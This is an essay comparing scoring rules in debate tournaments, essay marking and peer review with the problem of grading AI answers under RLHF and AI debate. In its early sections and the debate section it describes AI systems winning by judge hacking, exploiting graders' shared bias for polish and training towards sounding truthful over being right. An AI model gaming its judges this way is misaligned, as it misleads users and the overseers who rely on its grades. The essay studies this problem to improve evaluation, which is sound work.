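# What debate judging, essay marking and peer review teach about grading AI arguments

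## Why graders reward presentation, and why it matters for AI

Companies that build AI systems rely on judges to tell good answers from bad ones. The judge may be a person or another AI model (an "AI judge"), and developers use the verdicts to compare systems and to train them. Often the judge cannot check the answer, because it is about medicine, law or a large body of computer code, and the judge has a few minutes and no specialist knowledge. But the judge can see how the answer is presented, including its wording, confidence and references. Debate tournaments, examination boards and scientific journals have had the same problem for much longer, and they wrote scoring rules to deal with it.

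Suppose a medical test gives the right result 99% of the time, for both ill and healthy people, and one person in a thousand has the disease. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to be ill?

A polished answer might read, "The probability is 99%. The manufacturer's validation study established this level of accuracy in several thousand patients, so the result is effectively conclusive and calls for prompt referral." A plain answer might read, "I think it's about 9%. Out of 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99 of those test positive, but so do 999 healthy ones, so the probability is 99 out of 1,098."

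The plain answer is right. The polished one confuses the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. A statistician sees this immediately. A grader who is new to the problem can follow the arithmetic in the plain answer but can't tell whether it is the right calculation, and may prefer the polished answer because it cites a study and never says "I think".

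### What a grader might be marking

A judgment like this one mixes several qualities. *Style* is how an argument is expressed, including its wording, length, layout and delivery. *Tone* is the attitude an argument conveys, above all how confident or friendly it sounds. For example, "effectively conclusive" sounds more confident than "I think". *Sourcing* is the evidence cited for a claim and whether that evidence supports it. *Substance* is the reasons and evidence, apart from how they are expressed, and *correctness* is whether the conclusion is true.

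An argument can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. "All mammals give birth to live young, and the platypus is a mammal, so the platypus gives birth to live young" is logically valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false and the platypus lays eggs. "Seven is a prime number because it is odd" has a true conclusion but a bad reason, since nine is also odd and isn't prime. Someone who writes that smoking causes lung cancer and cites a survey of how many adults smoke has made a true claim without supporting it. The validation study cited in the polished answer has the same problem. It may be real and accurately reported, but it has no bearing on how rare the disease is, which is what brings the figure down to 9%. Good substance makes a correct conclusion more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because even a careful argument from the best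 available evidence can reach a false conclusion if that evidence is wrong.

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria, with scales or points, for what a judge should reward. *Holistic scoring* means giving the whole piece one mark. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple example for rating AI answers from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 if it is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", a 2 if it is partially correct but confusing or incomplete, and a 1 if it is incorrect or unhelpful. A grader who misses the error in the polished answer would give it a 4 or 5. A grader confused by the sums in the plain answer would give it a 2. Nobody can tell from the mark alone whether correctness or clarity determined it.

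In *analytic scoring*, examiners give each criterion a separate mark, then usually weight the marks and add them up. This leaves a more informative record than a single overall mark. But a judge who cannot check correctness still has to give a mark for it, and will base that mark on something else, such as presentation.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

Marks need to be both reliable and valid. They are *reliable* if different judges, or the same judge on two occasions, give the same mark. They are *valid* if they measure what they should, which is a different sense of the word from the one used in logic. Marks that vary widely from judge to judge can't measure the answer well, but consistent marks may still measure the wrong thing. For example, ten graders might all wrongly prefer the more polished of two answers.

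Ratings can be reliable without being valid, but psychologists were tempted early on to infer validity from reliability. Norsworthy, in *The Validity of Judgments of Character* (1908), reported on five judges who rated people on eight traits. The judges' second ratings stayed close to their first, and the five judges' ratings were close to one another. For one person's intellect, Norsworthy put the odds at 99 to 1 that an unlimited number of such judges would come within 3.6 points of a score of 90. Norsworthy concluded that the ratings stood for "some actual quantitative value" and that character could be measured. The agreement is a good argument against pure chance, but it doesn't exclude a mistake that all five judges shared, such as rating a person's reputation.

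Wells had stated the missing condition a year earlier in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, writing that the measurements that vary least are the most accurate "in the absence of constant error". A constant error shifts every judge's mark in the same direction. We can write a judge's mark as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the true quality of the answer, *b* is a bias that all the judges share and *e* is the judge's individual error. When the marks of *n* independent judges are averaged, the individual errors largely cancel, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but *b* stays the same size. A larger panel therefore gives steadier marks, but if all its members like polish, the marks are still biased and their steadiness makes them look more trustworthy.

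### The halo effect

In his 1920 paper *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike used the marks that army officers gave their men to describe one such error. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports some of the figures as correlations, where 0 means no connection between two sets of ratings and 1 means a perfect one. One judge's marks for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets correlated at .58 with the marks for leadership, .64 with those for character and .51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same men, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and flying ability, a highly specialised skill, was .67. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high to reflect the cadets' actual qualities. In his view, the raters formed a general impression of each man as rather good or rather poor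 and let it influence every separate mark. Psychologists use the term *halo effect* when a judge's impression of one quality affects the marks for others.

Some good qualities do go together in people, and a correlation between ratings cannot distinguish a real link from one that exists only in the judge's mind. Later researchers raised this objection to halo statistics in general. The .51 correlation between ratings of intelligence and physique is hard to attribute to a real link, but a clean test has to change one quality, hold the others fixed and see which marks change.

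Even careful judges can show a halo effect, because their overall impression of an answer changes how they see its features. Brevity, for example, can seem efficient if the judge already likes the answer and thin otherwise. In analytic scoring, a judge impressed by fluent prose may raise the mark for accuracy as well as the mark for style, so the rubric counts one impression twice. According to the textbook, the average rater will not shed this bias "unless the scale itself aids him to do so". Most rubrics from debating bodies, examiners and journals can be read as attempts at such a scale.

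### How human judgments train an AI model

Developers train AI models on the marks graders give their answers, so a biased mark can change how a system answers everyone, whereas a biased essay mark harms one student. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and developers later applied it to language models. RLHF has three steps.

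1. People compare outputs. Christiano and colleagues showed them pairs of video clips one or two seconds long; for a chatbot, the pair is two answers to the same question. The person picks the better one.
2. Researchers fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a second model that assigns each output a number, and they adjust it until the numbers predict which output people prefer.
3. A training algorithm then adjusts the main model, over many rounds, so that its outputs get higher numbers.

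The reward model stands in for people because people are slow and expensive. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, so the reward model scored the rest according to whatever they happened to like.

The fitting rule resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

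exp *r*(A) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)).

To illustrate the effect of a small bias with invented numbers, suppose graders choose the more polished of two equally correct answers 60% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of polish. Suppose also that graders are poor at detecting errors, and choose the correct one of two equally polished answers only 55% of the time. The gap for correctness is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the two values simply add, a polished wrong answer outscores a plain right one by about 0.2. An answer that is both polished and right scores highest, so on easy questions being right doesn't lower a model's reward. On hard questions, polish is easier to achieve than correctness, so training pushes the model towards polish. A 60 to 40 lean would be hard to notice in any single judgment, but it affects the reward for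 every answer.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption covers slips, the *e* in the sum above, but not the shared bias *b*.

Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative on the screen. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that preferences can reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the grader's own views. They planted rhetorical tricks in AI debates to see whether judges would fall for them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe the extreme case, in which graders cannot tell true outputs from false ones and RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

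RLHF is now only part of training. Lambert describes it as largely concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, developers can reward correct results directly. Anthropic writes in *Teaching Claude why* that when it trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training was RLHF data from chats. It has since added documents about the principles it wants the model to follow, examples of advice on ethical dilemmas, and a wider range of training environments. But where answers can't be checked, a judge still has to decide which one is better.

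### AI debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to help that judge. In *AI debate*, two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's case.

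A second example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two figures is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general version. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to attack the proposed solution, the same judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy, since human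 judges are not algorithms.

Irving and colleagues' debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as something to test in each setting. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than their judges at persuasion and deception.

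Irving and colleagues also worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the other side has shown a different one to be misleading. Under the proposed rules, a debater need only expose one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for each point they leave unanswered. Among the remedies they suggest is a majority vote of several judges, which helps against individual mistakes but much less against a bias the judges share. They also concede that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would not solve this, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on and the two could collude in consistent lies.

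To measure what the opponent adds, researchers need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues used *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. In half the sessions, they had the adviser knowingly defend the wrong answer. They also doubled the length allowed per turn so that the judge would read as much argument as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has only one expert and cannot trust that expert.

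In all these arrangements, a system can win by *judge hacking*, which means exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* for AI systems that train against an AI judge, and they attribute the danger to the judge's systematic errors. Random errors favour each side about equally over thousands of verdicts, so a system cannot exploit them, but it can exploit a consistent error every time. The critic in a debate can do this as easily as the system that gives the answer. For example, the critic could write a long, confident objection to the plain answer's 9% that cites the validation study.

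## International debating: style as a separate mark, or as part of the argument

In a debating competition, organisers announce a statement called the *motion*, give each team a side and appoint judges to decide who argued better. The judges rarely know much about the subject, which may be nuclear disarmament in one round and child custody in the next, so they are in much the same position as the grader of the two answers about the medical test.

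Judges at the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), for secondary-school teams, give style a separate mark, while judges at the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) count it only as part of what makes an argument persuasive. A WSDC debate has two teams of three. Each speaker gives an eight-minute speech, and each side then gives a four-minute reply. WUDC uses the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams of two, two on each side, prepare for fifteen minutes and each speaker gives a seven-minute speech. The judges then rank the teams from first to fourth.

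### The World Schools mark sheet

Under WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), a judge marks each main speech out of 100, with 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy. Content is the argument "divorced from the speaking style", and style is the way the speaker speaks. Strategy covers choices such as which issues to take up and how much time to give them. A speaker who identifies the critical issues but answers them weakly should get a poor mark for content and a good one for strategy.

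To separate content from style, *Notes for Adjudicators* (Erskine, Dixon and colleagues, 1995) tells debate judges to mark content as if they were reading the arguments instead of hearing them. WSDC's *Judge Training* for the 2023 championship tells them to mark it "as if ChatGPT is judging". This approach removes the voice and gestures, but a transcript keeps the wording, length and confident tone, so a phrase like "effectively conclusive" is just as impressive in print. An AI answer is usually in writing already, so imagining it on paper doesn't help a grader.

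Main speeches must score between 60 and 80, so judges use only a fifth of the scale. Content and style each get 24 to 32, and strategy gets 12 to 16. An average speech gets 28 for content, 28 for style and 14 for strategy, or 70 in all. For the 2022 championship, WSDC's *Judge Training* set out what earns each mark. A speaker who gets 29 or 30 for content backs most arguments with deep analysis and very credible examples. One who gets 26 or 27 starts from plausible premises but tends to rephrase a claim instead of explaining it. A speech that is choppy with too many "uhms", or too fast to follow, gets 26 or 27 for style. A speaker who gets 30.5 or more for style varies volume and speed to suit the room, and pauses to let a point sink in.

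With those descriptions in hand, a judge could honestly fill in the sheet like this:

| | Content | Style | Strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker with better arguments | 30 | 26 | 14 | 70 |
| Speaker with better delivery | 27 | 31 | 14 | 72 |

The second speaker scores two marks more than the first, despite rephrasing claims that the first would have explained. If all three members of each team spoke like this, the gap would be six marks before the reply speeches. In WSDC's guide for judges, a gap of 5 to 10 marks means that one team was "clearly better".

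In one practice case from WSDC's *Judge Academy*, written for the 2024 championship, a speaker finds the right issues but answers mostly with straw men, which are distorted versions of the other side's arguments. The speaker also describes the issues emotively, which makes them seem more important. The suggested verdict is "average to slightly above average", because style and strategy make up for the weak content. The 2025 rules are stricter about one kind of straw man. A speaker who falsely claims that the opponents gave no reasoning should lose style marks, and also content and strategy marks if the aim was to dodge a critical claim.

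At the championship itself, each judge votes for a team and the majority wins, while the marks help to rank teams and speakers. WSDC tells its judges to decide first who won the important issues and then make the marks agree. If the team with better delivery has more marks but the judge believes the other team won, the judge has to revise the marks. This prevents the totals from overriding the judge's decision, but it also makes the marks harder to interpret, since a 28 for content may be a judgment of the argument or a later adjustment. In the United States, the National Speech & Debate Association's *Norms in World Schools Debate* (2023) uses the same format but awards the round to the team with more points.

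### Stated weights and real weights

Content and style can each carry 40 marks on a mark sheet and still affect the ranking unequally, because their influence depends on how widely judges spread their marks. If a judge gives every speaker 28 for content, only style and strategy determine that judge's ranking.

A little statistics makes this exact. Let *T* be a speaker's total and *x* the mark for one criterion. The share of the differences in *T* that comes from *x* is

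Cov(*x*, *T*) / Var(*T*).

The variance, Var(*T*), measures how widely the totals spread, and the covariance, Cov(*x*, *T*), measures how much the mark and the total rise and fall together. The shares of the three criteria add up to 1. When the three marks are uncorrelated, each criterion's share is its variance divided by the variance of the total.

Suppose a judge feels unsure about the arguments and keeps the content marks close together, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of half a mark. The strategy marks have the same spread. Style is easier to judge, so those marks have a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 2.75. Style accounts for 2.25/2.75, or 82%, of the variance in speakers' total marks and content for 9%, although each has a stated weight of 40%. These spreads are invented, but judges who can't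 check an argument have good reason to mark this way, because a content mark near the average is the safest.

WSDC's bands offer some protection. Content and style each have a range of eight marks and strategy has four, so a judge who used every band in full would spread the marks in the stated proportions. But WSDC's trainers say speakers realistically score between 64 and 76, and the rules don't show which of the three marks judges keep within a narrow range. Organisers would have to analyse completed ballots to find out.

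If good delivery raises the content marks too, through the halo effect, those marks will be well spread out, and the formula will attribute a large share of the differences to content even though delivery caused them. Organisers can correct for uneven spread by rescaling the marks for each criterion before adding them up, but rescaling can't remove the effect of style from a content mark. WSDC's *Judge Academy* doesn't ask judges to separate the three marks strictly, and tells them the marks are "not discrete categories" because the three qualities work together to convince a listener.

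### Style without a mark of its own

University debating treats style as part of the argument. When WSDC explained to its judges in 2023 how British Parliamentary debating differs from its own format, it said that analysis and style in British Parliamentary "are not separate criteria on which an argument is assessed", and that neither persuades on its own. On this view a speaker persuades by giving reasons and getting them across, so an assertion without reasons earns little, however well it is delivered.

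World Schools marking resembles a sum of style and content, so more of one makes up for less of the other. British Parliamentary marking is closer to a product, with style as the fraction of the reasoning that reaches the audience, although neither championship describes its marking this way. If a speaker's reasons are worth 30 and nine-tenths of them get across, the speech is worth 27. A speaker whose reasons are worth 20 can't score above 20, however good the delivery. The hesitant speaker in the table would lose marks only for reasoning that the hesitation hid from the listeners, and the fluent one would gain nothing for restating claims gracefully.

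This arrangement removes the separate reward for polish but not the halo effect, because the judge still has to estimate how good the reasons were. It also leaves organisers no style mark to inspect afterwards. On a World Schools ballot, they can at least see that a judge gave, for example, 31 for style and 27 for content.

The 2015 edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* separates rules from guidance. Judges apply the rules, which cover things like off-putting style and whether an argument was logically persuasive. Guidance is only advice to speakers, such as to label their points or draw examples from a range of cases. Judges must not penalise a team for ignoring it, and the manual notes that speakers who label their points aren't necessarily more persuasive. A grader who gives an AI answer extra credit for headings and numbered points is treating guidance as a rule. WUDC adjudicators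 overhauled the manual in 2021, and the team for the 2026 championship in Sofia updated the current edition.

There is a reasonable case for letting tone count even when it has no separate mark. Many motions depend on how much something matters as well as whether it will happen, and tone helps convey how much it matters. A speaker who reads out a famine's death toll in a flat, routine tone misleads the audience about its importance, even if every figure is right. In a *Judge Academy* practice case, a speaker with rigorous arguments earns credit for also using emotive rhetoric to convey their importance.

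The case for treating style as part of the argument is much stronger for values than for probabilities. A grave tone can help a listener grasp how bad a disease would be, but it doesn't show how likely a particular patient is to have it. The polished medical answer uses "effectively conclusive" in place of a calculation. Emotive language can also exaggerate importance as easily as convey it. The speaker with the straw men got style credit too, for making the issues seem more important.

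### The ordinary intelligent voter

Judges who reward persuasion need to know whom the speakers should persuade. WSDC uses a hypothetical "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows current affairs, knows basic facts, has no idea in advance who will win and is willing to be convinced. University judges adopt a similar role. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), a journal published by a university debating club, Stephen Llano describes a "reasonable person" who knows about world events but holds back any opinion until the arguments are over.

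Judges in this role must set aside their expertise. In an example from WSDC's trainers, a team claims that the UK produced a million electric cars last year, and the other team doesn't challenge it. A judge who works in the field knows that the true number is 39,000, but must not reject the argument on that ground. Erskine and colleagues imagine a lawyer on the panel who knows that the International Court of Justice refuted a team's argument a week earlier. The lawyer should probably ignore this too, unless the ruling was a matter of "extreme public notoriety".

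The rule makes contests fairer. Without it, a result would depend on which experts were on the panel, and a team could lose to an objection it had no chance to answer because nobody had raised it. But it also means that a figure about 26 times too high may help to win a debate. Someone grading AI answers has the opposite priority, because a user who relies on the answer needs the correct number and gains nothing from a fair contest.

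Under the World Schools rules, a judge should mark a weak argument as weak "even if the other team does not expose its weakness". Yet WSDC's trainers forbid judges to mark an argument down because of a rebuttal the judges thought of themselves. The two instructions are compatible if a judge distinguishes a gap inside the argument from an objection from outside it. "Crime will fall because we say so" has a gap that any attentive listener can see. "Crime will fall because sentences will be longer" gives a reason, and a judge who remembers research against it should leave it to the opponents to raise that research. Erskine and colleagues add that when a major argument is plainly weak, the team that fails to answer it may be more at fault than the team that made it.

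This works only when the voter can see the gap. The polished medical answer has a gap in its argument, but a voter who has never seen the problem before won't notice it, so the answer keeps its credit unless an opponent explains the mistake.

The trainers also forbid judges to fill gaps in a team's argument. A judge may not think, "You gave the wrong reasons, but I know some good ones, so I'll give you the marks." This rule is especially useful for expert graders, who can easily supply from memory a step that a fluent answer left out.

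Judges pay much less attention to sources. WSDC judges look for credible examples, but teams in short-notice debates may take only dictionaries and a one-volume encyclopaedia or almanac into the preparation room. An example therefore counts as credible if it sounds credible to the ordinary voter. Unlike American school debate, these two formats have no detailed rules for evidence.

### Panels and the speaker scale

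World Schools panels have an odd number of judges, at least three. Under the 2025 rules, the judges sit apart, complete their mark sheets alone and hand them in before they confer. They confer only to brief the judge who will explain the decision to the audience, and can't change the result.

WSDC's briefings for 2022 to 2024 describe a different order, in which judges take about five minutes to reach a preliminary verdict, talk for up to twenty minutes, and then fill in their ballots separately. They may change their minds during the discussion, but they don't have to agree. British Parliamentary panels try to agree on a joint ranking and vote if they can't.

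Judges who mark before talking make more independent errors, which a panel can average out, while judges who talk first can discover that they missed an answer or misheard a claim. WSDC's trainers seem aware that confident judges may sway the others. They ask judges to avoid phrases such as "this is such an obvious win" and to spend the discussion on points that are hard to evaluate and matter to the result.

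University judges also give each speaker a single overall score. In the conversion table WSDC gives its judges, the university scale runs from 50 to 100, and an average speech gets 75.

Maria English and James Kilcup, also in the Monash Debating Review, distrust these scores so much that they want tournaments to stop publishing individual rankings. They describe judges adding a few points at the last minute to make the totals fit the result. They also think judges give higher scores to speakers who did well at earlier tournaments, partly because a famous speaker may challenge a low score, whereas a 67 for an unknown beginner "will ruffle few feathers". They argue from experience and offer no measurements, but such a halo effect is plausible.

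### Bias in the scores

In the same issue, Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 scores from the European university championships of 2001 to 2013 and the 2013 world championship. Men scored on average 1.2 points a round more than women. If there were no real difference, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred billion tries. For comparison, each extra year of experience went with about 1.8 more points.

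The gap alone doesn't show that judges were unfair. Men had been to more previous championships, and Pierson estimated that this explained part of the difference but probably not all of it. The scores can't show whether men also gave better speeches or judges gave them more credit for equally good ones. Women scored 0.6 points above their usual level when the motion concerned gender, perhaps because they knew more about it or because judges were readier to believe them. Pierson suggests testing such explanations with an experiment that keeps the speech the same and changes only the speaker's gender.

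For the two 2013 tournaments, Pierson also knew which judge gave each score. She compared each judge's scores for women, and separately for men, with the scores other judges gave the same speakers. After she allowed for the number of judges tested, no individual judge showed a statistically significant lean towards men or women. However, 17 judges had worked at both tournaments, and those who leaned towards men or women at one tended to lean the same way at the other (p = .03).

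So judges probably differ in their leanings, and the differences persist. But Pierson's test compares judges with one another, so a leaning they all shared would cancel out. This is the shared bias *b* from the previous section, and it could produce a gap between men and women even if every judge passed the test.

Pierson notes in a footnote that a speaker's confidence probably makes a speech more persuasive, that height may too, and that both may correlate with gender. This is a harder problem because a judge asked to reward persuasion can respond to confidence without breaking any rule.

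Style is also hard to judge when debaters speak English as a second language. World Schools judges must make allowance for accents but otherwise judge these debaters as if they were native speakers, with no bonus for the extra difficulty. Erskine and colleagues tell judges not to mind if such a speaker pauses to find a word. But under the 2022 style descriptions a choppy speech gets 26 or 27 out of 40, and a judge may not be able to tell whether a speaker is searching for a word or has poor delivery.

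Gemma Buckley and Melanie Tedja surveyed debaters about discrimination based on language, race, religion and nationality. A third of respondents said they had been victims of it, as did 40% of those who spoke English as a second language. Half agreed that judges tended to favour Western examples. Many respondents thought it reasonable for command of English to affect results, since debating is public speaking. Buckley and Tedja disagree, and want organisers to tell judges to evaluate the logic and evidence underneath the language. They think the usual advice to "try your best" to understand the words focuses on the wrong thing. The survey can't show how many marks judges deduct for a grammatical slip, but it does show that debaters disagree about whether fluency is part of the skill being judged.

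Kate Falkenstein looked for regional bias in the knockout rounds of two world championships, in Manila and Berlin. In Berlin she could identify the "independent" judges, whom the organisers had chosen for their experience. There, 21% of teams advanced when the panel had no independent judge from their own region, compared with 52% when it had one and 60% when it had two or more.

The evidence is thin. It comes from 80 results, with a p-value of .05, and the test assumes that the results are independent. They aren't, because two of the four teams in a room advance, so one team's success makes another's less likely. The organisers also chose which judges went where. Falkenstein did check whether European and Australasian teams were simply better. In a statistical model that included region and seeding, only having an independent judge from its own region predicted whether a team advanced.

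In 26 pairings in Berlin, one team had two independent judges from its region on the panel and its opponent had one, and each side advanced exactly half the time. If judges were voting for their own region out of loyalty, the team with two should have advanced more often. Falkenstein suggests instead that judges find familiar arguments and speaking styles more persuasive, and that one colleague who understands the other team is enough to make them reconsider. If she is right, discussion can correct a bias as long as at least one judge doesn't share it, but a panel whose members all like the same kind of polish has no such judge.

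### Giving judges the facts in advance

Organisers can address the ordinary voter's ignorance more directly by supplying the missing facts. Before some university debates, they show everyone an "information slide" with a few lines of background on the motion. Llano and Shengwu Li argued over this practice in the same issue of the journal.

Llano wants organisers to stop using slides. He regards debate as a game that is valuable because it lets players work out for themselves how to approach a subject, and he thinks slides impose a view of what the debate ought to be about. He also argues that slides violate the reasonable-person standard, because a reasonable person wouldn't believe a few unsourced lines on a screen. A speaker who introduces a fact, by contrast, has to explain where it comes from and why it matters. If a motion needs specialist knowledge, Llano would hand out reading before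 the tournament and hold a public debate on the subject.

Li replies that without shared facts, debates take place in "Debate-land", a generic Western democracy where the only facts are those that undergraduates happen to know. In a debate on legalising the sale of kidneys, for example, one side says that donating a kidney is almost free of risk and the other says that it is dangerous and debilitating. The judge doesn't know the medical research, so the debate becomes a contest of invented statistics. A slide could state that about 0.03% of donors die in surgery and that the rest live as long as other people. This also helps a team that already knows these facts, because it no longer has to worry that the judge won't believe them. Li argues that Llano's reasonable person doesn't have to find the slide plausible, because it is part of the debate's administration, like the motion itself.

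Li's argument is stronger where a debate depends on a few settled facts, because a judge who can't check a statistic will otherwise go by how confidently the speaker delivers it. But Llano's worry about sources still applies, because Li relies on organisers to research the facts carefully, and a mistake on the slide would mislead both teams and the judge.

A slide also supplies only facts, and a judge who has all the facts may still not see which inference is sound. In the medical example, the question included the figures, and the two answers disagreed about how to combine them.

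At both championships, judges reward the team that would best persuade a fair non-expert. Even a judge with the right facts and sound reasoning is not asked to decide whether that team's conclusion is correct. In the knockout rounds of the World Schools championship, a coin toss decides which team proposes the motion. If the coin had landed the other way, the winning team would have argued for the opposite conclusion and might well still have won.

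## American school debate: rules for evidence

In American school debate, a speaker who quotes a source must be able to produce it during the round. A speaker who has changed the author's meaning can lose the debate and have to leave the tournament. The standard is lower at the World Schools championship, where an example counts as credible if it sounds credible to an ordinary voter.

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) applies the same evidence rules to its three main formats. In *policy* debate, two teams of two argue about what a government should do, in speeches of five or eight minutes. In *Lincoln-Douglas*, one debater argues against another about a question of values. In *Public Forum*, teams are also two against two, but no speech lasts more than four minutes, and many of the judges are parents or volunteers who have never debated. Organisers announce the topics in advance,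 so debaters arrive with files of quotations.

### Reading a card

Debaters call a prepared quotation a *card*. The NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) counts a fact, statistic or example as evidence only if the debater can attribute it to a specific, authoritative source, and treats anything else as the debater's own opinion. Reading a card takes four steps.

1. The speaker gives the author's last name and the year of publication.
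2. The speaker marks where the quotation begins and ends, with a clear pause or by saying "quote" and "unquote".
3. The speaker reads the highlighted parts aloud. The words in between must stay on the page, where opponents can see them. Debaters may not replace them with dots.
4. If an opponent or the judge asks, the speaker hands over the full citation and the original. For a book, this means a copy of the page along with the pages before and after it.

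Paraphrases have to meet the same standard. Private letters and emails don't count, because opponents can't check them. In NSDA's *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes* (2025), the committee reaffirmed that students may use generative AI for research but may not cite its output.

The judge learns very little about a source from hearing the evidence read aloud. The speaker doesn't have to state the author's qualifications, so "Smith, 2024" could be an epidemiologist or an undergraduate. The written citation must include the qualifications if the original source gives them, but someone has to ask to see it.

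The NSDA's definition of an original also has a gap, because it accepts a page from a commercial handbook of debate quotations or from a debate camp's files. Opponents who check a card against such a page may be comparing one copy with another, and they won't notice an error in the handbook unless they find the quoted article. The debater who read the card is still responsible for its accuracy.

### Challenging a card

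The penalties depend on what the debater did.

| Violation | What the debater did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Added or removed words in a way that changed the author's conclusion, such as deleting "not" | Loss and disqualification |
| Non-existent evidence | Could not or would not produce the source, or produced one that lacks the quotation | Loss and usually disqualification |
| Clipping | Claimed to have read a whole highlighted passage but skipped some of it | Loss and no speaker points |
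| Straw argument | Presented as the author's view a position that the author described only to criticise it | Loss and no speaker points |
| Faulty citation or marking | Left out the year, for example | Up to the judge |

The straw-argument rule allows debaters to quote a claim the author believes, even if the author disagrees with their conclusion. *The growing need for evidence ethics in debate* gives the example of an author who writes that cars cause mass pollution but thinks it is acceptable to drive them. A debater arguing against cars may quote the sentence about pollution, because the author believes it. Quoting it would break the rule if the author had included it only as an opponent's view.

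A debater who doubts a card can say so in a speech, and the judge weighs the criticism like any other argument. To make a formal allegation instead, the debater must declare it and name the violation, which has to be distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence. WDCA's *2026 WSDT Judge Packet* (2026), written for Wisconsin's state tournament, allows judges to go online to check a source. The accused team loses if the judge upholds the allegation; otherwise the accusers lose. On a panel, each judge rules without consulting the others and the majority decides.

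The accusers also carry the burden of proof. In one of the NSDA's worked cases, a team accuses its opponents of removing the word "not" from a quotation, but the allegation fails because the team has no copy of the original.

A team that stops the round to allege distortion wins the debate if the judge upholds the allegation and loses if the judge rejects it, so the team has to consider more than whether the card is genuine. Suppose *p* is its estimate of the probability that the judge will uphold the allegation, and *w* is its estimate of the probability that it will win if the debate continues. Stopping the round helps only if *p* is greater than *w*. A team with an 80% chance of winning should not challenge a card even if it is 70% sure of proving distortion, while a team with a 10% chance can gain from an allegation that will probably fail.

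The first team could do better still by waiting until after the round, when its coach has 20 minutes to give notice of an allegation of distortion or non-existent evidence. If the team has won, it doesn't need to complain, and if it has lost, a failed allegation can't make it lose again. Its chance of winning is about *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*, or 94%. This works only where judges announce the result straight away, as they do in Wisconsin. The penalty for a failed allegation deters frivolous accusations, but it also gives a team that is ahead a good reason to leave a bad quotation unchallenged.

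Checking evidence also takes time, and debaters disagree about whose time it should use. The NSDA committee considered two proposals in November 2025. One would give a team a minute to find a card its opponents had asked for, then count any further searching against that team's preparation time. The other would require teams to share all their evidence before each speech. The committee postponed the decision until it had heard from more of its members.

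### The low-point win

Judges in these formats choose the winner and score the speakers separately. On NSDA's *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014), the judge gives each debater between 18 and 30 *speaker points*, then ticks "Affirmative" or "Negative" elsewhere on the form. The ballot also has a "Low-point win?" box for debates in which the winning team has fewer speaker points than the losing team. NSDA's *World Schools Debate Ballot* does not allow low-point wins.

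A policy judge could give more speaker points to the better-delivered speech in the World Schools table and still vote for the speaker with better arguments. NCFCA, a Christian debate league, for example, uses speaker points for a separate set of awards and to break ties between teams with equal records, as it explains in *Assigning Speaker Points* (2025).

Speaker points are a poor measure, so it helps that so little depends on them. In Wisconsin's 2024–25 tournament, according to WDCA, novice policy debaters with winning records averaged 28.45 points and those with losing records 28.09. In DebateDrills' *Forget Speaker Points?*, an experienced judge doubts that most judges could reliably tell a 28.4 from a 28.6.

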